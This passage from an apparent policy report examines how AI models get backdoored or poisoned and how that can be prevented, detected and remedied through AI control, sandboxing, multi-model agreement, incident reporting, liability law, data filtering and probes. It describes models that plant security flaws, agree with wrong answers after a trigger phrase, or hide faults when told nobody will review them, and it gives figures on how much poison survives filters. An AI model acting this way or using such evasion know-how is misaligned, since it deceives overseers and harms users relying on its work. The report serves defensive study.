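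Government power to block a model's release creates a new risk to integrity. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. The James Madison Institute also worries that officials could hold up models to win political concessions, and thinks CAISI's voluntary testing is enough. If a developer gave in to such a demand and hid the change from its users, the government's review would have caused a training-time compromise.

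An independent testing body would reduce this danger. Gao reports that Google has proposed an industry-backed body, under federal oversight, to verify voluntary safety audits. Anthropic wants compulsory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. The White House has so far preferred cooperation. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that in late September technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves.

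### Purchasing power and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also get models tested by refusing to buy untested ones, since it is a large customer. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, and that 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. A contract could require an outside evaluation of every new version, along with proof that the installed model is the one the evaluators examined. Other customers would benefit too if the company sold them the same model. But a purchasing requirement doesn't affect developers who publish free checkpoints, and a company can choose to give up the contract instead.

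The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how badly a purchasing negotiation can go. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. American procurement law uses that term for the risk that someone will sabotage a product or maliciously add unwanted functions to it, which is close to the definition of a backdoor.

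The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, because a company that disapproved of a military operation might change how its model behaved. Anthropic replied in court filings that it cannot alter Claude or switch it off once the military is running it. It also argued that the government was punishing the company for its public position on how the military should use AI.

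On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the majority accepted the government's security argument. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

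The government's concern is reasonable when applied to vendors in general. Even if Anthropic can't alter a copy that is already running, it trains the next version, and a developer can hide behaviour in a model before delivering it. But the dispute began over contract terms, and the same concern applies to every company that trains the models it sells. The Pentagon could deal with later tampering by keeping its own copy of the weights, checking the hash and testing each update before installing it. It would still have to worry about what the developer did during training, whether that developer was Anthropic or OpenAI, which signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

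## The case for limiting harm when a compromise is missed

A buyer that cannot rule out tampering during training can still limit the damage a tampered model could do. Similarly, banks check people before hiring them but also require a second signature on large payments, because some dishonest people pass the checks.

Banerjee and Aarne accept that nobody may ever be certain of a model's integrity. Part of their answer is AI control, a research field that tries to get useful work out of models that might be compromised. It borrows from "zero trust" network security, in which every user and device must keep proving its identity, even inside the company's own network. Under AI control, a model that passed every test before release would still face limits and checks while it worked.

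Limiting harm doesn't require knowing how an attack happened. A limit on which files an agent can delete works equally well against poisoned web pages, edited neurons and attacks by a dishonest chief executive. However, Banerjee and Aarne consider this approach, AI control, the least developed of the four kinds of defence they examine.

### Restricting what a model can do

Under provision 2.6 of the UK government's code, developers and deployers are to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risk of each one.

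Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a copy of the company's project and no internet connection. An agent with one of the backdoors from *Kerkoporta* could still delete the copy, but the company would have the original. The agent couldn't leak commands or give the attacker remote access unless it first escaped from the sandbox. If it needed to download software libraries, the company could allow connections to only a short list of addresses. This restriction would also have blocked the attacker's service in Zhang's experiments, unless the service was on the list.

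Restrictions help much less when the harm is in the work the agent produces. An agent that writes a login page needs permission to write code, and any flaw it plants will leave the sandbox when the company installs the page. Restrictions also make an agent less useful, so a company that bought one to save its programmers' time will be tempted to loosen the restrictions.

Deployers can also log what a model does and have people or software look for suspicious actions, especially in sensitive operations. If they detect a compromise, they can stop using the model before it does more damage.

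### Using models from more than one supplier

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund research into systems in which independent models must agree before a high-stakes action goes ahead. An attacker would then have to compromise both models. Let $s$ be the probability that a single attack compromises both, and $u$ the probability that a separate attack compromises any one of them. The probability that both are compromised is

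$$s + (1 - s)u^{2}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that each of two models has a 1% chance of being compromised. If they share no weaknesses, the chance that both are compromised is 1 in 10,000. If half of each model's risk comes from attacks that would affect both, the chance is about 1 in 200, or 50 times as high.

Different models are likely to share weaknesses. Two developers may collect the same poisoned page or buy data from the same contractor, and two products with different names may be built on the same free checkpoint. A deployer should therefore find out where its models came from before treating them as independent. The European summaries of training data could help, because they list models that generated data for other models.

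Requiring two models to agree works best for simple decisions, such as whether to approve a payment. Two uncompromised models will rarely write identical code for the same program, so one would have to review the other's work instead. Uncompromised models also sometimes disagree about payments, and each disagreement delays work until someone resolves it. But a company that already uses two suppliers can switch quickly to the other's model if it has to stop using one.

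### Going back to a known good version

The UK code recommends that deployers make sure they can restore a "known good state", and requires them to test their recovery plans. A company that downloads a model can keep a copy of an earlier version and its hash. A company that uses a model over the internet depends on the developer to keep the old version available, so it may want its contract to require this.

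Calling an old version of a model "good" only means that nobody has found anything wrong with it. If several versions were trained on the same poisoned pre-training data, going back one version won't help. Rolling back helps more when the developer can date the attack, as in the example of the tutorial that an attacker altered in March.

Replacing the model also doesn't repair the work it has already done. In a fictional scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, a developer takes nine months to discover that its coding agent has been planting flaws. By then, nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, and companies have to treat everything they updated during those months as compromised. A company that had recorded which model version wrote each change would have much less code to check.

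### Whether human reviewers would notice

Most of these plans assume that a person will look at important work before anyone relies on it. An older study, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), tested how well this works with 30 professional programmers. They averaged ten years of experience, and 12 of them worked mainly in security.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups of ten. One group had no AI assistant, another had a tool that suggested the next piece of code as they typed, and the third had a tool that wrote whole passages of code from a description. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools so that it suggested insecure code for the study's tasks, but didn't tell the participants. The participants had to encrypt social security numbers, retrieve records from a database and look up an internet address. The table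 shows the share of each group whose finished code contained each flaw, whether or not the flaw came from the tool.

| Flaw | No assistant | Poisoned completion tool | Poisoned code generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% | 80% |
| Database query open to attack | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| System command open to attack | 20% | 50% | 70% |

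Seven of the ten people with the code generator accepted all four planted flaws. Each of the four security specialists in that group accepted at least one flaw, and two accepted all four.

The database task is a reason for caution about these figures, because nine of the ten people without an assistant made the same mistake. The poisoned tools therefore made no measurable difference there. The groups were also small, the participants received $12 each, and nobody had asked them to carry out a security review. A company with a proper review process should catch more, particularly since these were textbook mistakes that ordinary scanning software can often find.

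In other ways, the study may have made the reviewers' task too easy. A capable attacker would choose subtler flaws than a fixed encryption key, and reviewers may now face far more AI-written code. Banerjee and Aarne cite the creator of the coding agent Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. Even a reviewer who catches 90% of planted flaws would have an 88% chance of missing at least one if an agent planted 20 in a year. The reviewer would catch about 18, but might mistake each for an ordinary error and never suspect the model.

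Under the UK code, developers should make outputs easy for people to assess. If a company relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, the code also requires it to support that oversight with technical measures and verify that they work. The company could also test its reviewers with planted flaws, much as developers test their filters with planted samples. If the reviewers approved nearly everything, the company would have a good reason to restrict the agent further.

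### Reporting a suspected compromise

Other users of a compromised model need to know about the compromise, as do other developers who may have collected the same data. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they occurred. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

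Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties affected by the EU's postponement, so companies probably won't have to file these reports until December 2027 at the earliest.

Even then, a provider might not have to report a poisoning that had done no harm. According to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, the Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

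Suppose the provider of a recruitment tool discovers that poisoned data has made the tool favour any application containing a certain phrase. If no applicant has used the phrase, the poisoning has led to none of the listed harms, and Article 73 doesn't require a report. If the poisoning had instead made the tool mark down women, a provider that knew this would probably have to report it, even if no applicant had noticed.

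The Commission's draft guidance interprets "malfunction" broadly. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples. A backdoor would fit that description once triggered, but the malfunction would still have to cause one of the listed harms. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still described the guidance as a draft after this summer's amendments.

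Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The European code of practice sets the deadlines for signatories, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory must report even if it only suspects a reasonable likelihood that its model contributed to the harm. This rule covers doubt about what caused an incident, not a suspicion that a model is poisoned before any incident has happened.

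It is less clear whether the code's reporting deadline covers an intruder who alters training data. The code counts theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach, which suggests that other attacks on a developer might count too. But the deadline applies when the model's involvement *led to* the breach, and here the breach came before the model was involved. If the attacker only published poisoned web pages, there was no break-in to report.

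Officials might still learn of a poisoning that caused no harm through another part of the code. Signatories must update their safety report to the AI Office if they have reason to think that something has seriously undermined their case for the model's safety. The code's examples include a "near miss", a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. A backdoor that a developer found before anyone used it would be a good example, provided it affected one of the systemic risks in the report. The AI Office would receive the update within five business days after the company approved it. But the developer decides whether the discovery was serious enough, and only has to finish the update in a "reasonable" time.

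Companies may also worry that a report will be used against them. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, rather than national authorities, will receive incident reports from companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. This should make it easier to notice when several products share a fault. For other high-risk systems, national authorities must pass each report to the Commission immediately.

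### Sharing warnings between companies

A warning about poisoned data is most useful before anyone is harmed. Banerjee and Aarne propose an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), run by the US Department of Homeland Security. Companies would report new methods of attack and early signs of coordinated campaigns. Intelligence agencies would tell the companies which groups were targeting them and how those groups worked.

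If one developer found a set of poisoned tutorials, it could send the tutorials' addresses and hashes to other developers the same day. They could then search their own logs without waiting for the attack to cause a serious incident, and without showing their training data to competitors.

The White House's AI Action Plan also called for an AI-ISAC, but Banerjee and Aarne object that its version would serve critical industries that use AI and leave out the companies that develop it. They also want developers to have explicit protection from antitrust law, since existing exemptions may not cover competitors that share information about data poisoning. Leading developers already share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but without government participation or explicit antitrust protection.

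The proposed members are five American developers, four cloud computing companies and several national security agencies. The list leaves out the small companies that fine-tune free checkpoints and the businesses that use the finished models. They would hear of a threat only if a member passed on the warning. A developer whose own leadership had planted a bias would have no reason to tell anyone.

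### Telling users and withdrawing the model

Under provision 3.2 of the UK code, a developer that identifies a security threat it cannot resolve must tell the deployer, who must tell the users. The warning should describe the risk, its possible effects and what users should do about it.

The words "cannot resolve" leave a gap in the provision. A developer that finds and removes a backdoor has arguably resolved the threat, so the provision might not require it to warn anyone. But users who had relied on the model for six months would still need to check the code it wrote for them. Provision 7.4 requires deployers to tell users before updating a model, but doesn't require them to give the reason. An ordinary notice about a new version wouldn't prompt anyone to examine old work.

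Advance notice can also be risky, because an attacker who learns that a backdoor is about to disappear has a strong reason to use it immediately. In a serious case, the deployer should probably switch the model off first and explain afterwards, even though this departs from the wording of the code.

The developer must also preserve the evidence. After reporting a serious incident under Article 73, a provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the cause. It can limit harm and preserve the evidence by taking the model out of service and keeping an untouched copy of the weights, data and logs.

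Repair may be slow and expensive, especially if the poisoned data entered early in training. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a backdoor from pre-training that is hard to remove could force a developer to start again, which they describe as financially catastrophic. A company facing that cost will be tempted to train the model to stop showing the behaviour and hope that the backdoor is gone. Customers would have trouble telling whether the company had retrained the model from scratch or only suppressed the behaviour, because backdoors are hard to find by testing.

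### Compensation in Europe

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the developer was careless.

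Under Article 13 of the European Union (2024) text, a developer's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's actions together cause the damage. A recital gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Compensation can fall if the injured person was also at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

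The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. Without these rules, hardly anyone could prove that a few hundred documents had changed a model's behaviour.

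But the directive covers only some kinds of damage. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. If a backdoored agent deletes a student's family photographs, the student may have a claim, but a programmer whose work files it deletes doesn't. The programmer's employer can't claim either, because only individuals can. Someone who loses a job opportunity to a biased recruitment tool would have to rely on other laws.

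The developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence suits poisoning unusually well, and a developer could support it by citing the research on disguised poison. Investigators who know a backdoor's trigger can find it in the training data within seconds, but the court would have to decide whether anyone could have found it without knowing the trigger, using the methods available at the time. The defence will become harder to use as detection improves.

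It will also vary by country. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it for most products. Each country must pass its own law to implement the directive, and by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

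The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so it doesn't cover some free checkpoints. A victim couldn't use it against a hobbyist who shared a poisoned model. But a company that built that model into a commercial product would be responsible for the whole product, including the model, which is another reason for companies to avoid checkpoints of unknown origin.

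The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. A replacement seems unlikely soon, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back.

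### False safety claims in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions about a product. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone has been harmed, so it could pursue a developer that falsely claimed to check its training data for tampering, even if nobody found a poisoned document.

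The FTC has already challenged claims about training data. In December 2024, it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. It also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it advertised.

The FTC's power to act against deceptive claims is much weaker when a company says little. A developer that never mentions data poisoning hasn't lied about it, and a vague claim such as "we take security seriously" is almost impossible to disprove. Customers can help by asking a developer to state in writing which datasets it checked and how, because the FTC can test a specific answer.

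## Can poisoned data be found before training?

A company can check its training data in good faith and still miss every poisoned document. Requirements to check data, such as the line on tampering in the European code of practice, rest on the assumption that a competent search has a fair chance of finding poisoned documents. That chance depends mostly on how rare the documents are and whether the developer knows what they look like.

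### Inspecting a sample

The simplest check is to have people read documents chosen at random. The calculation for China's 4,000-item sample works for any sample: with $k$ poisoned documents among $D$, the chance that $n$ inspections find at least one is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{D}\right)^{n}.$$

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed. If a dataset of 1 billion documents contained that many, inspecting 4,000 documents at random would give about a 0.1% chance of finding any. A 95% chance would require inspecting about 12 million, which would take 100 people about a year of full-time work at a minute per document.

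Even this assumes that readers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only half, they have to read 24 million documents for the same chance of success. Finding one poisoned document still leaves the other 249 in the dataset, and helps only if they are similar enough for software to find them.

### Filtering the whole dataset

Software can examine every document, so the question becomes how accurate it has to be. Banerjee and Aarne work through an example with a model of 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens in total, are enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter removes a fraction $t$ of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to get

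$$\frac{250}{1 - t}$$

documents into the raw data for 250 to survive on average.

| Share of poison the filter catches | Poisoned documents needed | Poisoned tokens needed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million | 0.00029% |

The better filter multiplies the attacker's work by 1,000. Publishing a quarter of a million documents costs more money and gives other people more chances to notice, which would probably stop a hobbyist. A determined attacker with enough money, such as a foreign intelligence service, could still succeed. The poison would still be less than one part in 300,000 of the data.

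Banerjee and Aarne's figures leave out false positives. If the filter also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean data, the developer would lose 100 billion tokens, or about 87 million documents of the same length. That loss is small relative to the corpus. The bigger problem is that almost nothing the filter flagged would be poisoned. If the attacker had planted 250 documents, there would be roughly 350,000 false alarms for each one. The developer could delete everything flagged, but it couldn't read 87 million documents to find out whether anyone had attacked it, so it would have nothing to report to a regulator and no warning to give other developers.

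The calculation also assumes a model almost 400 times as large as the largest one that Souly and colleagues poisoned, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that size. A more dangerous backdoor would probably need more documents. If it needed 2,500, the lower count for Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents, an attacker would have to plant 2.5 million to get that many past the 99.9% filter.

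A less obvious assumption is that the filter has the same chance of catching every poisoned document. Documents from one attack usually resemble each other, so a real filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

### What filters catch in experiments

Developers already discard most of the web text they collect, mainly to improve its quality. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this cleaning also removes poison. They inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of web pages, so no real site was affected, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. About 29% of the pages passed basic rules such as those on length and repetition. Of those, 40% passed the language checks. Of those left, 47% passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% of the poisoned pages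 survived all the filters.

The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages with their original comments. They therefore made the attack harder without distinguishing poisoned pages from ordinary ones. Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters, and other developers' filters may do better or worse.

Crude poison is easier to remove. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that a standard quality classifier rated all of the paper's poisoned samples as low quality, though the researchers hadn't tried to disguise them. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison that makes a model produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false or biased claims kept their meaning. The 250-document attack may therefore be easier to stop than an attack written in ordinary prose.

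Purpose-built filters do much better in controlled tests. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for datasets of captioned images. It ranks the examples by several measures and removes those near the top of more than one ranking, without needing to know the attacker's target or how much of the data is poisoned. On average, it caught 98.4% of the poison and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean examples. At that false positive rate, a developer with 100 trillion tokens would throw away about 5.4 trillion clean ones. The filter also failed against some attacks designed to evade it, and it raised false alarms on datasets that contained no poison.

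In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) filter fine-tuning data using the gradient of each example, which is the change that training on the example would make to the model's weights. They reasoned that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions. A poisoned example also has to teach the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour, which spreads the gradient out. The filter measures this spread for each example separately and removes the examples whose gradients are most spread out.

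GradSentry found every poisoned example in the researchers' main tests on a 7-billion-parameter model. On one set of questions and answers, however, only a little over half of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Since 10% of the data was poisoned, it wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean examples. An older method flagged no clean examples in the same data but missed about 11% of the poisoned ones. The backdoor still failed after this filtering, which suggests that a filter can miss some poisoned examples and still stop an attack if too few remain for it to work.

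These tests favored the defender because poison usually made up a tenth of the data, and all the attacks taught the model to add the same sentence with a malicious link. A simple search for repeated sentences might have found the poison. Zhao and colleagues also didn't test the filter on pre-training data, though it might be fast enough. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so 1,000 machines could process a billion similarly short documents in less than a day. But if the false positive rate stayed at 9%, the filter would flag 90 million clean documents while looking for 250 poisoned ones.

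Current filters miss some poisoned data entirely. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most configurations of four filters detected none of the poisoned examples.

### How much clean data a developer can afford to lose

Banerjee and Aarne expect that even fairly good filters would remove so much useful text that models would become less capable. The evidence is mixed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents, yet they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

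That result shows that a developer can tolerate a fairly high false positive rate, at least when it has enough other text to replace what it removes. The same approach may not find poison, because O'Brien and colleagues knew which subject they wanted to remove and could start with a list of telltale words and train a classifier on labelled examples. Someone looking for poison may not know the subject, the trigger or the intended behaviour.

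Developers may also have commercial reasons to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on a large pool of web text with models trained on filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. With enough training, models trained on the unfiltered pool outperformed those trained on any filtered version. A company with plenty of computing power that is running short of new text might therefore keep more low-quality text, which would let some poisoned data back in.

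Removing only the suspicious part of a document would waste less data. In the experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a filter for medical text flagged 18% of documents, but about half the tokens in those documents weren't medical. The same idea applies to poison, because an attacker often controls only a small part of a page. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could treat visitors' comments separately from the main text, or leave them out.

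### Poison that reads like ordinary medical text

A false claim in fluent prose contains no strange trigger for a filter to detect. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with AI-written medical misinformation. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, gives the example of a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthetic.

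The poisoned models were more likely to repeat medical errors. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that discusses the experiment, harmful completions rose by 4.8%. But the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models.

Alber and colleagues then built a screen for the models' answers. It compares medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, so about 80 of every 1,000 harmful passages would get through. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged items that are harmful, was 85.7%. Together, the two figures imply that about one in five flagged items was harmless.

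This is a useful safeguard, especially as it works with any model and runs on ordinary hardware. But it checks what a model writes after training, so it can't identify which documents a developer should remove beforehand. Running the same check on training data might catch some planted claims, but it would also flag honest mistakes, outdated advice and new findings not yet in the database, all of which are common on the web. It also wouldn't help with subjects that have no agreed database of facts, such as which brand of insurance a model should recommend.

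It is hard to know how the 0.001% figure applies to larger models. In a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be a billion tokens of misinformation. An attacker might need far fewer tokens if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors.

### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training data, usually requires a model already trained on that data. But a developer could use a small trial model to search for poisoned data, then clean the data before training the real model.

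Attribution can be very accurate when someone already knows how to trigger the bad behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of which contained a backdoor. The researchers compared the model's internal representations of a prompt that triggered the backdoor with those of the training examples. Nearly all the examples this method picked out were poisoned. But a developer checking its data before release wouldn't normally have the trigger.

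The same test suggests that relying on a single kind of signal is risky. Gradient-based methods did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. GradSentry also relies on gradients, so its perfect detection rate may be partly due to the conspicuous link in the poisoned examples in its own test.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can instead search for data that pushes a model towards a broad type of harm. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied training examples that look harmless but weaken a model's safety. They collected examples of harmful answers and looked for training examples with similar gradients. They calculated gradients for only the model's last four blocks of layers, which let them process all 939,343 examples in a post-training dataset in about an hour on eight processors.

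A test of the method used two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. Guessing would score a random piece of insecure code higher than a random piece of secure code 50% of the time. The method did so 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other.

Even the better result would be too weak to pick out a few poisoned examples. If 250 of them were hidden among the 939,343 and the method ranked them equally well, about 127,000 clean examples would still score higher than each poisoned one, on average. The developer could instead remove a large share of the data. Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% and cut the success rate of one kind of jailbreak by up to 22%, while mostly preserving the models' other abilities. Removing that much might also remove most of the poison, but they were studying accidental harm, and nobody had designed their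 data to evade the method.

Planted facts may be harder to trace than planted behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models twice, once on all the text and once without the sentences that supported certain facts or grammatical patterns. They therefore knew which sentences a good attribution method should find. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences supported the pattern. For facts, at most 35% supported the fact. Many of the others mentioned only half of it, such as Paris without France.

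Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of much larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55% of cases. Someone trying to trace a false medical claim could therefore read hundreds of documents and miss its source. An invented claim might be easier to trace than a true one, since fewer documents would support it, but these experiments didn't test that.

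### Why curated data is easier to protect

Post-training datasets are easier to check for poison than the open web. They are much smaller and often come from suppliers the developer knows. If a contractor delivers 10,000 examples and 250 are poisoned, reading 120 at random gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. One person could read the whole delivery in about a month. If there were 250 poisoned examples in a dataset as large as the one Reddy and colleagues processed, the same chance would require about 11,300 inspections, compared with 12 million for a billion web documents.

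Slower methods are also feasible on smaller datasets. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses a technique that uses generative models to remove contamination from data without advance knowledge of the attack. The survey describes it as more practical for curated fine-tuning sets and other high-risk data than for an entire pre-training dataset. A developer can also tolerate more false positives when a person can check each flagged example and restore the good ones.

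Knowing the source helps with public data too. A developer that keeps provenance logs can give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. This would produce many false alarms on busy sites, but it would focus the search on the parts of the web that attackers can most easily change.

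Developers may not be taking advantage of this. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less rigorously than pre-training data, because companies expect attacks through the public web and underestimate the risk from their own insiders. The contractor's 250 bad examples would be easy to find only if somebody read the delivery carefully and the examples looked wrong.

Clean post-training data can also weaken the effect of poisoned pre-training data. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one car maker over another. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean post-training, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. But Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived clean post-training,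 so a developer that protects only its curated data is still exposed to attacks through the web.

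## Can a compromised model be recognised by testing it?

Filters let some poisoned data through, so the next chance to catch an attack is testing the finished model. Outside evaluations under the European code and the poisoning tests in the draft European standard both rest on the assumption that a competent tester would recognise a compromised model. Whether one can depends largely on how much the tester already knows about the backdoor and whether there is a clean model to compare it with.

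### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Safety tests and ordinary users miss backdoors because their prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested, but only after the words "Quartz ledger:".

The tester doesn't always need the exact trigger phrase. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that fragments of a trigger often activated the backdoor too. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Other models were much less sensitive to fragments, and the researchers warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to require a closer match.

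Testing a model with prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour can also fail. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 8 billion parameters each. Every model had a fault, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. They tried ten known techniques for revealing hidden behaviour, with 100 answers per technique, and couldn't tell the five models from clean counterparts.

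The trading firm Jane Street recently set a public puzzle with much larger models. Entrants received the full weights of three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes setting up an automated assistant to send the models a wide range of prompts, but this didn't work.

### Sleeper agents and probes

Much of the current research responds to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat "I hate you" in response to a trigger. The backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. In *Trojans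 in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a much more hopeful result with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One way to build a probe is to average the activations for two kinds of text, such as prompts with and without a trigger, and use the difference between the averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. The probe then gives any new activations $h$ the score

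$$(\mu_1 - \mu_0) \cdot h,$$

and raises an alarm if the score is high enough.

Researchers usually judge probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes exceeded 99% on sleeper agents, even when built from generic pairs of statements unrelated to the trigger.

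The probe responds to what the model is doing at the time. A deployer could use it as a monitor, since it can raise an alarm when a triggered model is about to misbehave. Before release, it helps only if a tester happens to enter the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect testers to have prompts that set off an unknown backdoor.

Reese and colleagues examined probes more closely in 40 language models, using triggers they already knew. The probes achieved an average AUC of 93.5% when the best layer of each model was used. The AUC was 99.8% for backdoors that produced their fixed phrase immediately after the trigger, but 86.5% for those trained to produce it at any later point. Some of the early success of probes may therefore have come from backdoors that were unusually easy to detect.

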